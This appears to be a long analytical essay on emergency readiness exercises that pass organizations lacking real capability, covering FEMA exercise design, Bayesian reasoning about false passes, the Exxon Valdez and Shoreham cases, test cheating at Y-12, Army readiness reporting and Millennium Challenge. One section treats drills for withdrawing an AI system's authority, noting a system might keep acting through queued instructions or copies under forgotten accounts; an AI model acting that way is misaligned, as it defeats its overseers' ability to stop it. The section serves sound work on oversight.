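# Readiness exercises that certify capabilities organizations do not have

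## What an exercise is supposed to show

A readiness exercise is a planned rehearsal of how an organization would respond to an emergency or to the failure of something it depends on. Hospitals rehearse mass casualties, cities rehearse floods, and grid operators rehearse a black start, which means restarting a power grid after a total blackout without electricity from outside. Exercises give people practice, but managers, regulators and the public also take a good result as evidence that the organization could cope. They are sometimes wrong. A power station in South Australia passed its black-start test and then failed to deliver the service when the whole state lost power in September 2016.

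A fallback is the people, equipment and procedures meant to carry on a function when the main system is gone, and a reversion is the actual switch from the main system to the fallback. A false pass occurs when an organization passes an exercise without having the capability being tested. How easily that can happen depends first on the kind of exercise.

### From the conference table to the field

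The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives the standard American definitions in *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a manual for planning, running and evaluating exercises. The manual divides exercises into those that people talk through and those they carry out.

The best-known exercise of the first family is the tabletop, in which participants sit together and work through a list of problems in a scenario presented by a facilitator. FEMA wants the facilitator to remind them that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". A tabletop is cheap and can reveal serious confusion, for instance that two agencies each expect the other to order an evacuation, but it cannot reveal equipment faults such as a flat battery. *Preparedness Exercises 2.0* (2011), by Brian Jackson and Shawn McKay of the RAND Corporation, points out that if nobody deploys people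 or vehicles, nobody learns that the vehicles break down or that crews take longer to arrive than the plan assumes. It adds that a planner who writes a clear scenario may leave out the confusing and wrong reports that come in during a real disaster, and the exercise then misses one of the main causes of commanders' mistakes.

The second family starts with the drill, which covers a single operation or function, such as evacuating a building or switching to manual control. Staff of FEMA's Region 10 office held their annual relocation drill in Bothell, Washington, on September 23, 2025, according to a regional bulletin from FEMA (2026). Such a drill can show that staff are able to move, but not whether they could manage an earthquake from the new site. The HSEEP manual includes this limit in its description of drills, listing "performance in isolation" among their characteristics.

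In a functional exercise, which is wider in scope, the staff of a command post work in real time, taking calls and giving orders. The crews and trucks they command usually exist only as messages from a simulation cell, a room of exercise staff who play the agencies that are not taking part. In a full-scale exercise, the crews and trucks really move, several agencies take part, and actors may play the injured. This type of exercise costs the most and requires participants to imagine the least, but someone still decides beforehand what will go wrong.

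### Scripts, injects and notice

Planners record that decision in the Master Scenario Events List, a timeline of scripted events and the action they expect in response to each. Exercise staff called controllers deliver these events to the players one at a time. Each event, called an inject, might be a phone call reporting a chemical leak or a note that the radio network has gone down.

The list also provides for players who do not react. If an expected action fails to occur, controllers can release a contingency inject, which is meant, according to the HSEEP manual, to give players another opportunity to meet the objectives. Controllers may also prompt players directly to keep things moving. This is sensible for teaching, since a team that misses the first cue would otherwise sit idle for the rest of the day and learn nothing. But it makes the results harder to use as evidence of capability,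 because a real emergency has no controllers to give hints. A team that acted unaided and a team that needed a second hint can both end the day with the objective met, and the report will not distinguish them unless an evaluator wrote down the hint.

Scripted failures also can't show how likely real ones are. When an inject tells players that communications have failed, their response shows something about their ability to improvise. It doesn't show how likely communications are to fail, because, as Jackson and McKay point out, the planners forced the failure to happen. The same reasoning applies to failures the planners left out. An exercise that includes no generators can't show whether generators would break down.

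In an announced exercise, the people under test know the date beforehand. The HSEEP manual keeps the scenario from the players and asks planners who know it to act as "trusted agents" who reveal nothing. It doesn't keep the timing secret. Players receive an exercise plan and attend a briefing before the start, and the manual's glossary has no entry for a no-notice exercise. Organizers have good reasons to give notice. Large exercises put people and vehicles at some risk, take staff away from real emergencies, and alarm passers-by who haven't been warned about the smoke and sirens. But people who know the date can also prepare by charging the radios, filling the roster and putting the one engineer who understands the backup system on shift.

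### Testing a part and testing the whole

A component test checks one part of a fallback by itself. An end-to-end test runs the whole fallback, from the loss of the main system to the restored service. Black start, for example, takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. A small generator has to start without outside power and then start a larger unit. That unit has to energize a transmission line, and the line has to carry enough power to the next station to run its pumps and fans. Starting the small generator once a month tests only the first step.

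Testing every link separately leaves the connections between them untested. Jackson and McKay observe that isolating one part of a response removes the failures that would reach it from other parts and hides the damage its own failure would do elsewhere. Also, if five links each work 95% of the time, independently of one another, all five will work only about 77% of the time.

One way to compare tests is by their coverage, the share of possible faults each can reveal. Judging coverage requires a list of possible faults, and Jackson and McKay borrow a method from reliability engineering to make one. The analyst maps the response system, asks what could go wrong with each part, and estimates how likely and how serious each failure would be. Jackson and McKay look for failures in planning and organization, equipment, people, and outside conditions such as blocked roads. Planners can then see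 which failures their exercise had no chance of catching.

### Training, finding faults, certifying

Jackson and McKay list the official purposes of exercises as planning, coordination between agencies, public education, training and evaluation. They note that organizers sometimes expect one event to serve all of these purposes because events are expensive. The purposes that matter for judging what a result proves are training people, finding faults, and certifying that the organization is ready.

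A training exercise succeeds if people know more at the end than at the beginning, and tests before and after can measure this. Good trainers simplify the exercise, set tasks within reach, step in when someone is stuck, and go over the hard part again.

An exercise meant to find faults succeeds when something breaks. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has recommended scenarios that stress a response system "to the breaking point if possible". Engineers similarly overheat a component to see what fails first. An organization that fails such an exercise may still be able to handle the emergencies it is likely to face, and Jackson and McKay warn against assuming that failures under extreme overload would also occur in smaller incidents.

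Certification is meant to establish whether the organization as it stands, without help, would deliver a stated level of service on a day it did not choose. *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness* (Jackson, 2008) frames the public's question in much the same way and proposes measuring "response reliability". A later article by Jackson and McKay defines this as the probability that a response system will deliver a specific level of capability at a future incident. The definition has to include the level because a reduced capability can be enough for some disasters but not others. In their example, an area's plans allow it to feed 1,000 evacuees for a week, but poor coordination between aid organizations might cut that to 900, and several failures together to 600.

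An exercise can therefore be excellent training and weak evidence of readiness. The prompts that keep a lesson on track often also carry a team through tasks it would have failed without them. The HSEEP manual calls for achievable objectives, which is sound advice for teaching, but a test of readiness needs some tasks that an unready organization would fail. The manual's example of a good objective is that the staff of "Central City" put out a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing of a chemical spill. Meeting it shows only that the city can send an alert. Even when performance in such an exercise proves little, the participants may leave more capable than they arrived.

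FEMA's exercises usually produce an after-action report listing strengths and areas for improvement, and FEMA does not present them as pass-or-fail tests. Others treat completing an exercise as a certification. American hospitals must hold periodic exercises to be accredited, and Jackson and McKay note that officials cite a completed exercise as a demonstration of preparedness, although it is often unclear what it demonstrated, or how much.

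### What a pass proves

Probability theory gives a way to say how much. Let *p* be the probability that the organization is capable, as judged before the exercise. Let *s* be the share of capable organizations that would pass, and *f* the share of incapable organizations that would also pass, which is the false-pass rate. Then

P(capable, given a pass) = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

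The top line counts the capable organizations that pass. The bottom line counts everyone who passes, capable or not.

Suppose the odds beforehand are even, so that *p* is 50%, and that capable organizations pass 95% of the time, failing only through bad luck. If incapable organizations pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability of capability from 50% to 54%, and the organizers have learned almost nothing. If incapable organizations pass only 20% of the time, the same pass raises the probability to 83%. These figures are illustrative, but the difference between the two results comes entirely from the false-pass rate, since capable organizations pass equally often in both cases.

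Failing the easy exercise is much more informative than passing it. With a false-pass rate of 80%, a failure lowers the probability that an organization is capable from 50% to 20%, because few capable organizations fail an exercise this easy. Such an exercise can catch the worst cases and still be nearly useless for certifying the rest.

Repeating an exercise helps less than one would hope. Jackson and McKay treat one exercise as essentially one observation of a system in which failures occur partly by chance, and they want conclusions to rest on a whole program of exercises and real incidents. Five independent passes in the easy exercise would raise the probability from 50% to about 70%, but the passes are unlikely to be independent. An organization that passed the first time because the script never tested its weak point will pass the same script next year for the same reason. Later passes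 then add nothing to the first, so an organization can record successes for years while its fallback does not work.

The size of an exercise also affects what it can show. Jackson and McKay sketch the reliability of several response systems against the size of the incident. In very small incidents, good and bad systems look alike because even the one with the most problems has enough spare capacity to meet the demand. Their differences show only as the demand grows. A small, tidy exercise therefore has a high false-pass rate, even if everyone involved is honest and careful.

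The false-pass rate of a real exercise is hard to measure because usually only a real failure reveals which of the organizations that passed were incapable. Explanations of why incapable organizations pass therefore differ. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans that promise more than anyone can deliver "fantasy documents", and he sees much preparation as symbolic from the start. Others blame cheating and coaching, or honest tests of the wrong thing. A fourth explanation is that the exercise finds the fault but the organization doesn't fix it.

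### Withdrawing authority from an AI system

The same questions arise when an organization has handed a task to an AI system and wants to show that it could take the task back. In a drill of this kind, the organization withdraws the system's authority, meaning its permission to decide or act, so that the fallback must do the work. The drill involves two separate claims, that the AI system stops and that the function continues without it.

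A bank might let an AI system block or release suspicious card payments on its own. To test the first claim, engineers revoke the system's access and check that it no longer blocks or releases payments. They also have to look for queued instructions and for copies running under other accounts, but they may have an answer within an hour. The second claim depends on having enough trained people to handle the volume of payments. If the system settles 20,000 suspicious payments a day and a trained analyst can settle 100, the bank needs 200 analysts, with working tools and recent practice, for as long as the system is withdrawn. An hour's drill with a dozen volunteers will not show whether the bank has them.

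Either claim can be true while the other is false. A bank might have a reliable off switch but nobody to do the work, or enough analysts but a system that keeps acting through a forgotten account. So a test of the switch is no evidence about the analysts. In terms of the formula, if banks with and without a fallback both pass the switch test 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability that a fallback exists at 50%. A missing fallback does weaken the off switch in practice, because managers who know that payments will pile up within minutes have a strong reason not to use it.

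## The view that disaster plans and exercises are mainly symbols

Some organizations have to plan for disasters that nobody has ever managed, such as a reactor meltdown near crowded suburbs or a giant oil spill at sea. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke argues that such plans have no chance of succeeding and persist because they symbolize control and order. Their audience is mostly outside the organization: regulators, courts, neighbors and the press. If Clarke is right, an exercise of such a plan repeats the plan's claims in front of witnesses, and an organization with no working fallback could pass it without cheating.

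### How a plan becomes a fantasy document

Clarke was studying plans for nuclear war when the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska in 1989, and he went there to study the response. He found that Valdez, the town where the Alaska pipeline ends, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. During the trip, he told a former oil worker that the plans he was reading "read like fantasy documents". The phrase stuck, although Clarke says his technical name for them was symbolic plans.

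An operational plan sets out what people should do, and they have some reason to think it will work. Clarke's examples come mostly from fields where people practice, such as aviation and nuclear power, where pilots and plant operators rehearse failures in simulators. In a 2010 interview with Grist magazine, he also rated the chemical industry fairly well. A symbolic plan can look much the same on paper, with its maps, telephone numbers and lists of equipment, but nobody has the experience to support the plan's claims.

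Organizations that can't respond effectively to a disaster can't easily admit it. Clarke told Grist that there is no effective response to a large spill on the open sea, but that an oil company that said so would give somebody a political opportunity. Its planners therefore have to write a plan, and with no record of similar disasters to learn from, they borrow from disasters they know. Mauro Guillén, a sociologist who reviewed the book, calls this making "affinities" between the familiar and the unknown. An electric utility knows how to deal with storms, so it bases its plan for a reactor accident on its storm plans. According to Clarke, oil spill planners took what works for small spills in sheltered water and applied it, with little change, to a big spill.

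The borrowing makes the plan believable because it is partly true. The utility does know about storms. Guillén (2001) considers the book's main contribution to be its account of how managers then turn an uncertainty into a risk. Nobody can say how an evacuation of Long Island would go, but once it has a route map, a timetable and a number of buses, this uncertainty looks like a risk that experts have measured and a regulator can accept.

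Some of these plans are comical. The US Postal Service had a plan for nuclear war that set out the chain of command, replacements for dead managers and the available transport. When a congressional committee examined it in the early 1980s, members asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

### What Alyeska promised and what arrived

The Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound shortly after midnight on March 24, 1989, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alyeska, the company through which seven oil companies ran the pipeline, was responsible for the immediate response. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) draws on documents and about twenty interviews to compare Alyeska's 1987 contingency plan with what happened.

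Alyeska's plan was 248 pages long, and maps and equipment lists filled perhaps two-thirds of it. It had two spill scenarios, one of 4,000 barrels and one of 200,000. Alyeska included the larger one because state regulators insisted, gave it two pages, and noted near the top that it thought such a spill "highly unlikely".

| | Alyeska's 200,000-barrel scenario | March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of spill | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
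| Weather | Wind of 5 knots, seas under 5 feet | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles an hour |
| Boom (floating barrier) | On site within 2.5 to 5 hours | Loading delayed the barge by 10 hours; no boom around the tanker until at least 35 hours after the grounding |
| Dispersant (chemicals that break up oil) | No separate estimate; 9 to 17 hours in the smaller scenario | 4,000 gallons on hand, against a need of nearly 500,000 |
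| Coordination | Flawless communications, every agency in its role | Widespread complaints that agencies spent hours and days settling who was in charge |

Alyeska expected to recover half of the oil at sea and another 15% from the shore. Clarke, writing in 2010, was willing to call a recovery of 20% a success, and said that no response to a spill on open water had ever been successful. (In the same article he quotes a promise to recover 94% of the oil that reached the shore, right after mentioning the 8.4-million-gallon spill. That figure belongs to the 4,000-barrel scenario.)

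The planners were roughly right about the size of the spill and the weather in the first two days, but the response still failed. That counts against blaming bad luck, but it fits a rival explanation that Clarke reports, in which the plan was basically sound and people carried it out badly. Alyeska's president allegedly didn't believe the first telephone call and went back to sleep. The barge that carried the boom was awaiting replacement, and its 7,000 feet of boom had to be reloaded. One official compared the general indecision to that of a pilot who loses an engine and radios the airline's chief executive for instructions.

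Clarke replies that a faster crew would still have lacked supplies and equipment. The dispersant on hand was less than 1% of what the spill required, and some of the aircraft and additional supplies were as far away as Arizona. He also doubts that any amount of boom could have contained a slick that size. The dispersant shortage is the best evidence for his view, because skill could not have made up for it. The unloaded barge supports the opposing view, because it was an ordinary lapse that would have spoiled a good plan too.

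Clarke also doesn't think greed explains the plan, although he calls avarice "no trivial motivation in Alaska". The state's environmental agency had approved the plan, and the Coast Guard had cut back its ability to track ships near Valdez. Everyone who could have demanded a better plan had accepted this one, and the word "complacent" came up repeatedly in Clarke's interviews.

Valdez, however, is a case of regulators approving a document, not of an organization passing an exercise. According to Clarke, the authorities never required realistic tests of the equipment. Extending his argument to exercises requires a case in which someone rehearsed a fantasy plan.

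### Shoreham, where the county refused to play

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built a nuclear power station at Shoreham, New York. To get an operating license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it needed an emergency plan for the surrounding area and an exercise to test it. County governments normally take part in both, but Suffolk County, where the plant stood, refused. Its officials believed that evacuating Long Island would be impossible, the GAO later reported. LILCO then wrote its own plan, under which its employees and contractors would direct traffic, send out buses and advise the public.

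The plan had a legal problem as well as a practical one. In April 1985 a licensing board ruled that LILCO had no legal authority to carry out important parts of it, according to an NRC appeal decision. Opponents argued that an exercise would therefore be futile. When the federal agencies went ahead, the county made it a crime to play the part of a state or county official in such a test, according to a court filing in the Reagan Library. On February 10, 1986, a federal court overturned the ban (*Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986), and the exercise took place three days later.

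LILCO's staff did the work normally done by local government, and eleven federal employees played the missing officials. The federal employees were told to ask questions and request briefings but to let LILCO's organization direct the response, according to NRC's *FEMA Post Exercise Report for Shoreham Emergency Exercise of February 13, 1986* (1986). The exercise therefore could not test whether a real, hostile county government would help, argue or give its own orders. LILCO's managers had also decided beforehand not to sound the warning sirens, and the emergency broadcasts were simulated.

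In October 1985, FEMA told the NRC in writing that no exercise without the state and local governments could show enough for FEMA to find "reasonable assurance" that the public would be safe. The NRC asked for the exercise anyway. This part of the story best fits Clarke's argument, because the two agencies and a utility staged a large event that FEMA had already said couldn't settle the main question.

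More than 1,000 of LILCO's emergency workers took part in the exercise, and the 38 federal evaluators watching found many problems. Dispatchers at one staging area sent bus drivers out two hours after the declaration of a "site area emergency", one of the official alarm levels, and FEMA listed the delay as a deficiency. One driver went to the wrong garage and took over two hours to reach his transfer point. Another went to the wrong transfer point and finished his route only after a federal evaluator prompted him. When controllers introduced surprise messages about trucks blocking the evacuation roads, command post staff left critical information out of the messages they passed on, and the response was late.

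In the NRC's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988), a board of three judges concluded that the exercise had revealed "fundamental flaws", most of them in communications, and that LILCO could not have a full-power license until it corrected them. FEMA's witnesses told the board that if they had made an overall finding, it would have been negative. An earlier ruling, in December 1987, held that the exercise had been too narrow to meet the NRC's requirements.

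In a 1996 article, Clarke and Perrow used the Shoreham plant to argue that organizations use plans to justify increasingly complex systems, both to themselves and to others. The plans rest on little or no experience, they argued, and this is one reason organizations that run dangerous technologies learn so badly. Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist known for his work on accidents, was not neutral about Shoreham. *Charles Perrow CV* lists work in 1986 as a consultant and witness for the county legislature in its fight against the plant.

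The licensing record only partly supports their claim about learning. NRC staff told the board that LILCO had become substantially better at handling blocked roads between the drills of June 1986 and those of September and October. But they also noted that only LILCO's contractors had watched these drills, that each worker trained just once a year, and that repeated drills with slightly different roadblocks contain few surprises. LILCO did learn, but perhaps only about roadblocks. The staff also thought utility workers were harder to train for a nuclear accident than people who regularly handle emergencies, which is a reason to doubt how far a utility's experience with storms would carry over.

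LILCO failed at Shoreham, so the exercise there is a poor example of one that certified something false. LILCO probably failed because it had an opponent. The county's lawyers could question witnesses in hearings that lasted four months and filled 8,694 pages of transcript. Nobody in a similar position had wanted Alyeska's plan to fail. Guillén stresses that the fantasy documents Clarke describes come out of conflict between companies, regulators, courts and protesters, and not simply from a powerful few. Shoreham suggests that the same conflict can also expose them.

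But the county's original doubt was never properly tested. According to an NRC document, the reviewers of a later exercise worked from assumptions about how the officials who had declined to take part would act in a real emergency. The exercise therefore assumed an answer to the hardest question instead of testing it. LILCO eventually convinced FEMA that it could evacuate people in time, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* recounts, but by then rising costs and public opposition had ended the project, and the plant never went into commercial service.

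### Form and practice

Clarke's argument belongs to an older line of thought in sociology. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to, and then let their daily work diverge from those structures. This lets a company keep its legitimacy without changing what its employees do. Alyeska's spill team is an example. Its members had once worked only on preparing for spills and responding to them. Clarke found that the company reduced the team in the early 1980s, and that by 1989 the team still formally existed but its members had their main duties elsewhere.

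Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in the 1990s that auditors often check whether an organization has a system of controls and look much less at what the controls achieve, so audits give comfort but little information. Exercise evaluators can do the same by checking that the emergency manual is on the shelf and the roster is up to date. At Shoreham, evaluators accepted rosters as proof that several centers could maintain staffing around the clock, although only one of LILCO's three shifts took part.

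Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that the "lessons learned" reports written after disasters are often fantasy documents too. They are meant to prove that somebody in authority has done something, and are not really about the causes of the disaster. It is hard to test whether anyone learned anything from a rare event, so people generally ignore the reports once they are published. Birkland offers this as a general theory, not as a count of how many reports are empty.

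Birkland's reasoning applies less well to exercises, because an organization can repeat an exercise and see whether the fault is still there. A report on an exercise becomes a fantasy document in his sense only if nobody checks whether the fault was fixed. The judges in the Shoreham case wanted such a check, in which LILCO would demonstrate the faulty parts again and FEMA would grade the result.

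### Sincere planners, useful plans

Some planners seem to know that their plans are unrealistic, but others clearly believed in them, so Clarke's argument need not be read as accusing planners of lying. Clarke told Grist that after he gave a talk on fantasy documents to a conference of regulators and oil industry people, a man quietly agreed with him and said "we kind of have to pretend" to have an answer to a big spill. By contrast, a Coast Guard vice-admiral who later oversaw the federal side of the cleanup reacted to news of the wreck with "That's impossible" and "we have the perfect system".

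Clarke's theory covers planners who believe in their plans as well as those who only pretend to. He describes a "disqualification heuristic", professionals' habit of filtering out bad news, such as the possibility of oil on many miles of coastline, and dwelling on good news, such as twelve years without a major accident. People who think this way can write a fantasy document in good faith. But if the theory includes them, planners' motives no longer help distinguish a symbolic plan from an honest mistake.

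How people react to a fact that contradicts the plan could show whether the plan is symbolic or they just hadn't noticed the problem. An honest planner who learns that the depot holds 4,000 gallons of dispersant, and that the large scenario would need over a hundred times as much, either buys more or promises less. If the plan is there to satisfy an audience that never visits the depot, he can leave it alone. Clarke shows that the shortage existed, but not that anyone at Alyeska compared the two numbers and decided to do nothing, so the Valdez evidence fits both a symbolic plan and inattention.

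Another objection is that planning can be useful even if the plan is bad, because people from different agencies meet, learn who does what, and come to trust one another. Clarke doesn't deny that planning can help, and Guillén notes that Clarke's book reviews several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. But the benefit of meeting depends on the right people being there. At Shoreham the county's officials stayed away, so LILCO's staff got to know federal employees who would not be doing the county officials' jobs in a real accident.

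The Alaska spill also provides little evidence of that benefit. At least five plans covered a spill in Prince William Sound, and coordination between agencies was one of their main purposes. Yet for several days no major organization put boom around the salmon hatcheries, including the one at Sawmill Bay, which was protected within six hours in Alyeska's scenario for a smaller spill. Fishermen from Cordova and other villages asked Exxon and then the state for help, without success. They pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out of the bay themselves. Clarke suggests that there may have been too much organization rather than too little, though he admits that a strong version of this claim would be an overstatement.

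An empty plan may be merely useless or it may do harm, and Guillén complains that the book wavers between the two. In some places the documents seem to have no effect on daily operations, and in others they make people less watchful and less willing to learn. Guillén suspects that they do harm. The reduction of Alyeska's spill team also suggests this, but twelve quiet years could have made the company overconfident even without a plan.

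### What would count against Clarke

The most serious objection to the theory is that people may call a plan a "fantasy document" only after it has failed. Nobody would have written a book about Alyeska's plan if the tanker had missed the reef. Clarke has a partial defense, because the features he points to were already visible in 1987. The plan assumed good weather and perfect communications, and it assumed even lighter wind for the larger spill than for the smaller one.

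Critics have also called emergency plans symbolic before a disaster. Before the Shoreham nuclear plant had run, Suffolk County declared in a resolution that appears in NRC licensing papers that any emergency plan for a serious accident there would mislead residents into thinking they were safe. No such accident occurred, so the case doesn't show that this judgment can be made correctly in advance. The county was also a party to the dispute and had an interest in making the claim.

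Clarke's book covers a dozen or so cases, by Guillén's count, which Clarke chose as examples of fantasy planning. They show that such plans exist and how people come to write them, but not how common they are among disaster plans. A fairer test would ask people who don't know the outcomes to sort a large number of plans by how much real experience supports them, then compare how each group of plans performed in emergencies.

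A cleanup that followed its plan and recovered a fifth of a large oil spill on the open sea would contradict Clarke's claim that nobody can do it. The wider theory could be tested by comparing the plans organizations publish with the ones they keep private. If plans are symbols for outsiders, a company's private plans should be more modest than the ones it sends to regulators. Finding the same impossible promises in both would suggest that the planners were wrong about what they could do. The theory also explains less where experience is plentiful. Engineers understand standby generators well and can start one whenever they like, so if a hospital's generator passes every test and then fails in a blackout, a shortage of experience is unlikely to be the reason.

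## The view that graded exercises invite cheating and coaching

A simpler cause of some false passes is that the people who take or run the exercise want a pass, and it is often easier to improve the result than the capability. A security company can lose part of its fee if its guards lose a mock attack. An officer can lose a promotion over a bad readiness report, and a military command can lose support for a doctrine it has spent years developing.

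### Who gains from a pass

The people being tested have the most obvious interest in passing, and their superiors usually share it because a unit's failure reflects on whoever trained it. Examiners should resist this pressure, but many work for the organization they are examining, helped develop the thing being tested, or would have to report a failure to someone powerful. Before Japan lost four carriers at the Battle of Midway in 1942, its officers played out their plan in a war game in which several Japanese carriers sank. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), the umpires canceled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle.

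Clarke's fantasy documents are plans to do the impossible, but cheating and coaching can also spoil tests of feasible tasks, such as defending a building. If this explanation is right, an organization should do well in tests whose contents it knows or can influence, and noticeably worse when outsiders set the test and keep it secret. Lowering the stakes should lead organizations to report more honestly, but it would also remove a reason to prepare.

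### The guards at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). A live mock attack there cost between $50,000 and $85,000 in the early 2000s, so planners simulated most attacks on a computer and checked a selection with real guards. On June 26, 2003, the guards faced four mock attacks. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, so the site manager became suspicious and started an inquiry.

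The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two of the guards had watched computer simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected their actions. The order of the attacks was secret, but the inspectors watched the simulations themselves and concluded that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They were also told that after the first attack, word of the order of the other three spread among the lower ranks. The inspectors called the results tainted and advised against relying on them.

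The leak doesn't prove that the guards would otherwise have lost. The live test was supposed to check the simulations, and an unexpected win could have meant that the simulations were too pessimistic, but after the leak nobody could tell whether they were. The manager noticed something odd only because he had a prediction to compare with the four wins, which would otherwise have looked like the result of good guarding.

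The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s, under several contractors. Some of these practices depended on advance notice of the exercise. Managers who knew the date could arm the people who normally covered for sick leave and medical appointments and hold them on stand-by. This provided six or seven more guards than real attackers would face on a usual shift.

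Managers also reportedly replaced less prepared guards with the best ones. Suppose that only three guards in a shift of ten can defend a building properly, and that the test uses a team of three. Managers who choose the team can pass every time, but a random draw would select those three only once in 120 draws. The result is accurate for the hand-picked guards but overstates the ability of the shift.

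Knowing the scenario helps even more. Guards said that managers had told them which building and wall the attackers would target and whether there would be a diversion, and that trucks were parked where they could serve as cover. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the exact number of attackers about three weeks ahead. In some cases they worked out a special plan that departed from the site's official one, so the exercise didn't test the plan they would follow in a real attack.

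Others alleged that some guards had taken the batteries out of the sensors they wore to register simulated gunshots, or had covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

The evidence for the 2003 leak is much better than for the rest. The inspectors found the witnesses "credible and compelling" but had no documents to support or refute their accounts. Two employees of the guard company, Wackenhut Services, denied passing on secret information. The company did have a motive, because its fee depended partly on its performance, and an opportunity, because its staff helped to plan the tests that its guards then took.

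Test material leaked again nine years later. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) recounts that after a security breach at Y-12 in July 2012, DOE sent inspectors to examine the guards, partly by testing their knowledge. Officials emailed the test to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* on the trade site Manufacturing.net. The test reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid". The employees said they hadn't noticed the heading, which labeled the document a test key. The Inspector General doubted that they had meant no harm but couldn't disprove it. The email hadn't told the recipient to keep the test secret, so the examiners' carelessness may have done as much damage as any dishonesty among the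 guards.

### More training than the year allows

Guards at Y-12 had to face mock attackers, but much of an army's information about its readiness comes from forms on which units certify themselves. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes how US Army officers fill in these forms. Wong and Gerras are retired officers who teach or do research at the US Army War College.

A 2002 study at the Army War College found that the training the Army required of company commanders added up to 297 days a year, though they had only 256 days available. In 2012 the Army's Inspector General visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all their mandatory training and paperwork in the cycle that prepares units for deployment. Yet units could rarely report that they had left something out.

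To learn how officers coped, Wong and Gerras talked with "scores" of them, including captains at Fort Benning and Fort Lee, staff officers at the Pentagon and former brigade commanders. Most discussions began with firm denials, but admissions followed after about 20 minutes. One captain said that a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, once for each man. Another told his platoons to gather round the radio, said "Don't touch girls", and reported the quarterly sexual assault training as done. A third had reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, although he expected all of them to break down if he was ordered to move them.

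These were conversations, not a sample survey, so they can't show how many officers file false reports or how often. The arithmetic is more conclusive, since a company that reported all 297 days complete must have shortened some of the training, reported training it never did, or trained on its days off.

Pentagon staff told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed the data, and one said he used to send in the same kind of data himself. Units still sent the reports up the chain, and the Army could answer questions from Congress on time. If every unit reports 100%, the figure is no evidence of readiness, but officers have a strong incentive to keep reporting it. *Lying to Ourselves*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the study, points out that an officer who admits falling short may destroy a career.

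American units in Iraq and Afghanistan had a similar incentive when they rated the readiness of the local forces they worked with. A colonel told Wong and Gerras that the ratings dropped when a new American unit arrived and rose again as it prepared to leave. Each unit was in effect grading its own work, and a low score at the start made the later improvement look bigger.

A false certificate doesn't always hide a missing capability. An officer with four hours between missions said he reused old slides in his reports so he could plan the next operation, and his soldiers were probably safer for it. In a later review, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that guards at Oak Ridge had signed attendance sheets for training they never received. Wackenhut argued that meeting DOE's qualification standards mattered more than hours of training, which has some force if the qualification tests are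 honest. But people who get used to signing falsely for pointless courses can start doing the same for vehicles, and a reader of the forms can't tell which entries the officer took seriously.

Wong and Gerras recommend fewer requirements and say commanders should be content when a unit reports 85%. In *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three*, they allow that the pattern may be as old as large bureaucracies, and they don't claim to have found a new decline in honesty.

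### Millennium Challenge and the sunken fleet

Examiners can also change the rules while an exercise is running. In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a war game set in 2007 that combined computer simulations with live troops and involved more than 13,500 service members. It cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The command designed and refereed the exercise to assess new ideas about warfare, chiefly "rapid decisive operations". It had spent years developing these ideas, so it had an interest in the result.

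The refereeing of an earlier game, Unified Vision 2001, had already raised doubts. According to the defense website War on the Rocks, the referees told the opposing commander, Paul Van Riper, that the American side had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, even though the American commander had never known where they were. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the game had corroborated the command's ideas.

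Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, also led the opposing side, Red, in Millennium Challenge. He concluded that the American side, Blue, was about to attack, so he struck first and sank much of its fleet. Van Riper (2002), *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, is his account of what happened next. It was secret until the Pentagon released parts of it in 2024. A retired Navy officer had judged that the losses included major warships and amphibious ships, but the control group ruled that only four ships had been lost, none of them of those types. Van Riper wrote that the group had worked backward from the minimum Blue needed to carry on.

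From the start, Red could not attack ships and aircraft on their way to the Gulf or begin a major offensive at night. The control group revised the night rules on July 28 and again on July 29, and in the last version only Blue could start a fight on land after dark.

On July 29 the exercise director also began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Nextgov (2002) noted that Van Riper told the Army Times he had quit midway, but his own report describes only how the director bypassed him. Red's air defense units had to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and strike them, and if that didn't work, controllers would switch the units off. Later, Blue could not gather enough force to attack four disputed islands, so the control group had Red's troops on two of them surrender. When Blue couldn't find the Red commander, the staff supplied his location every day until his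 scheduled death on August 9.

Changes like these directly raise the false-pass rate. Each one removed an obstacle that Blue had failed to overcome, so Blue would have landed its troops whether or not it could suppress air defenses.

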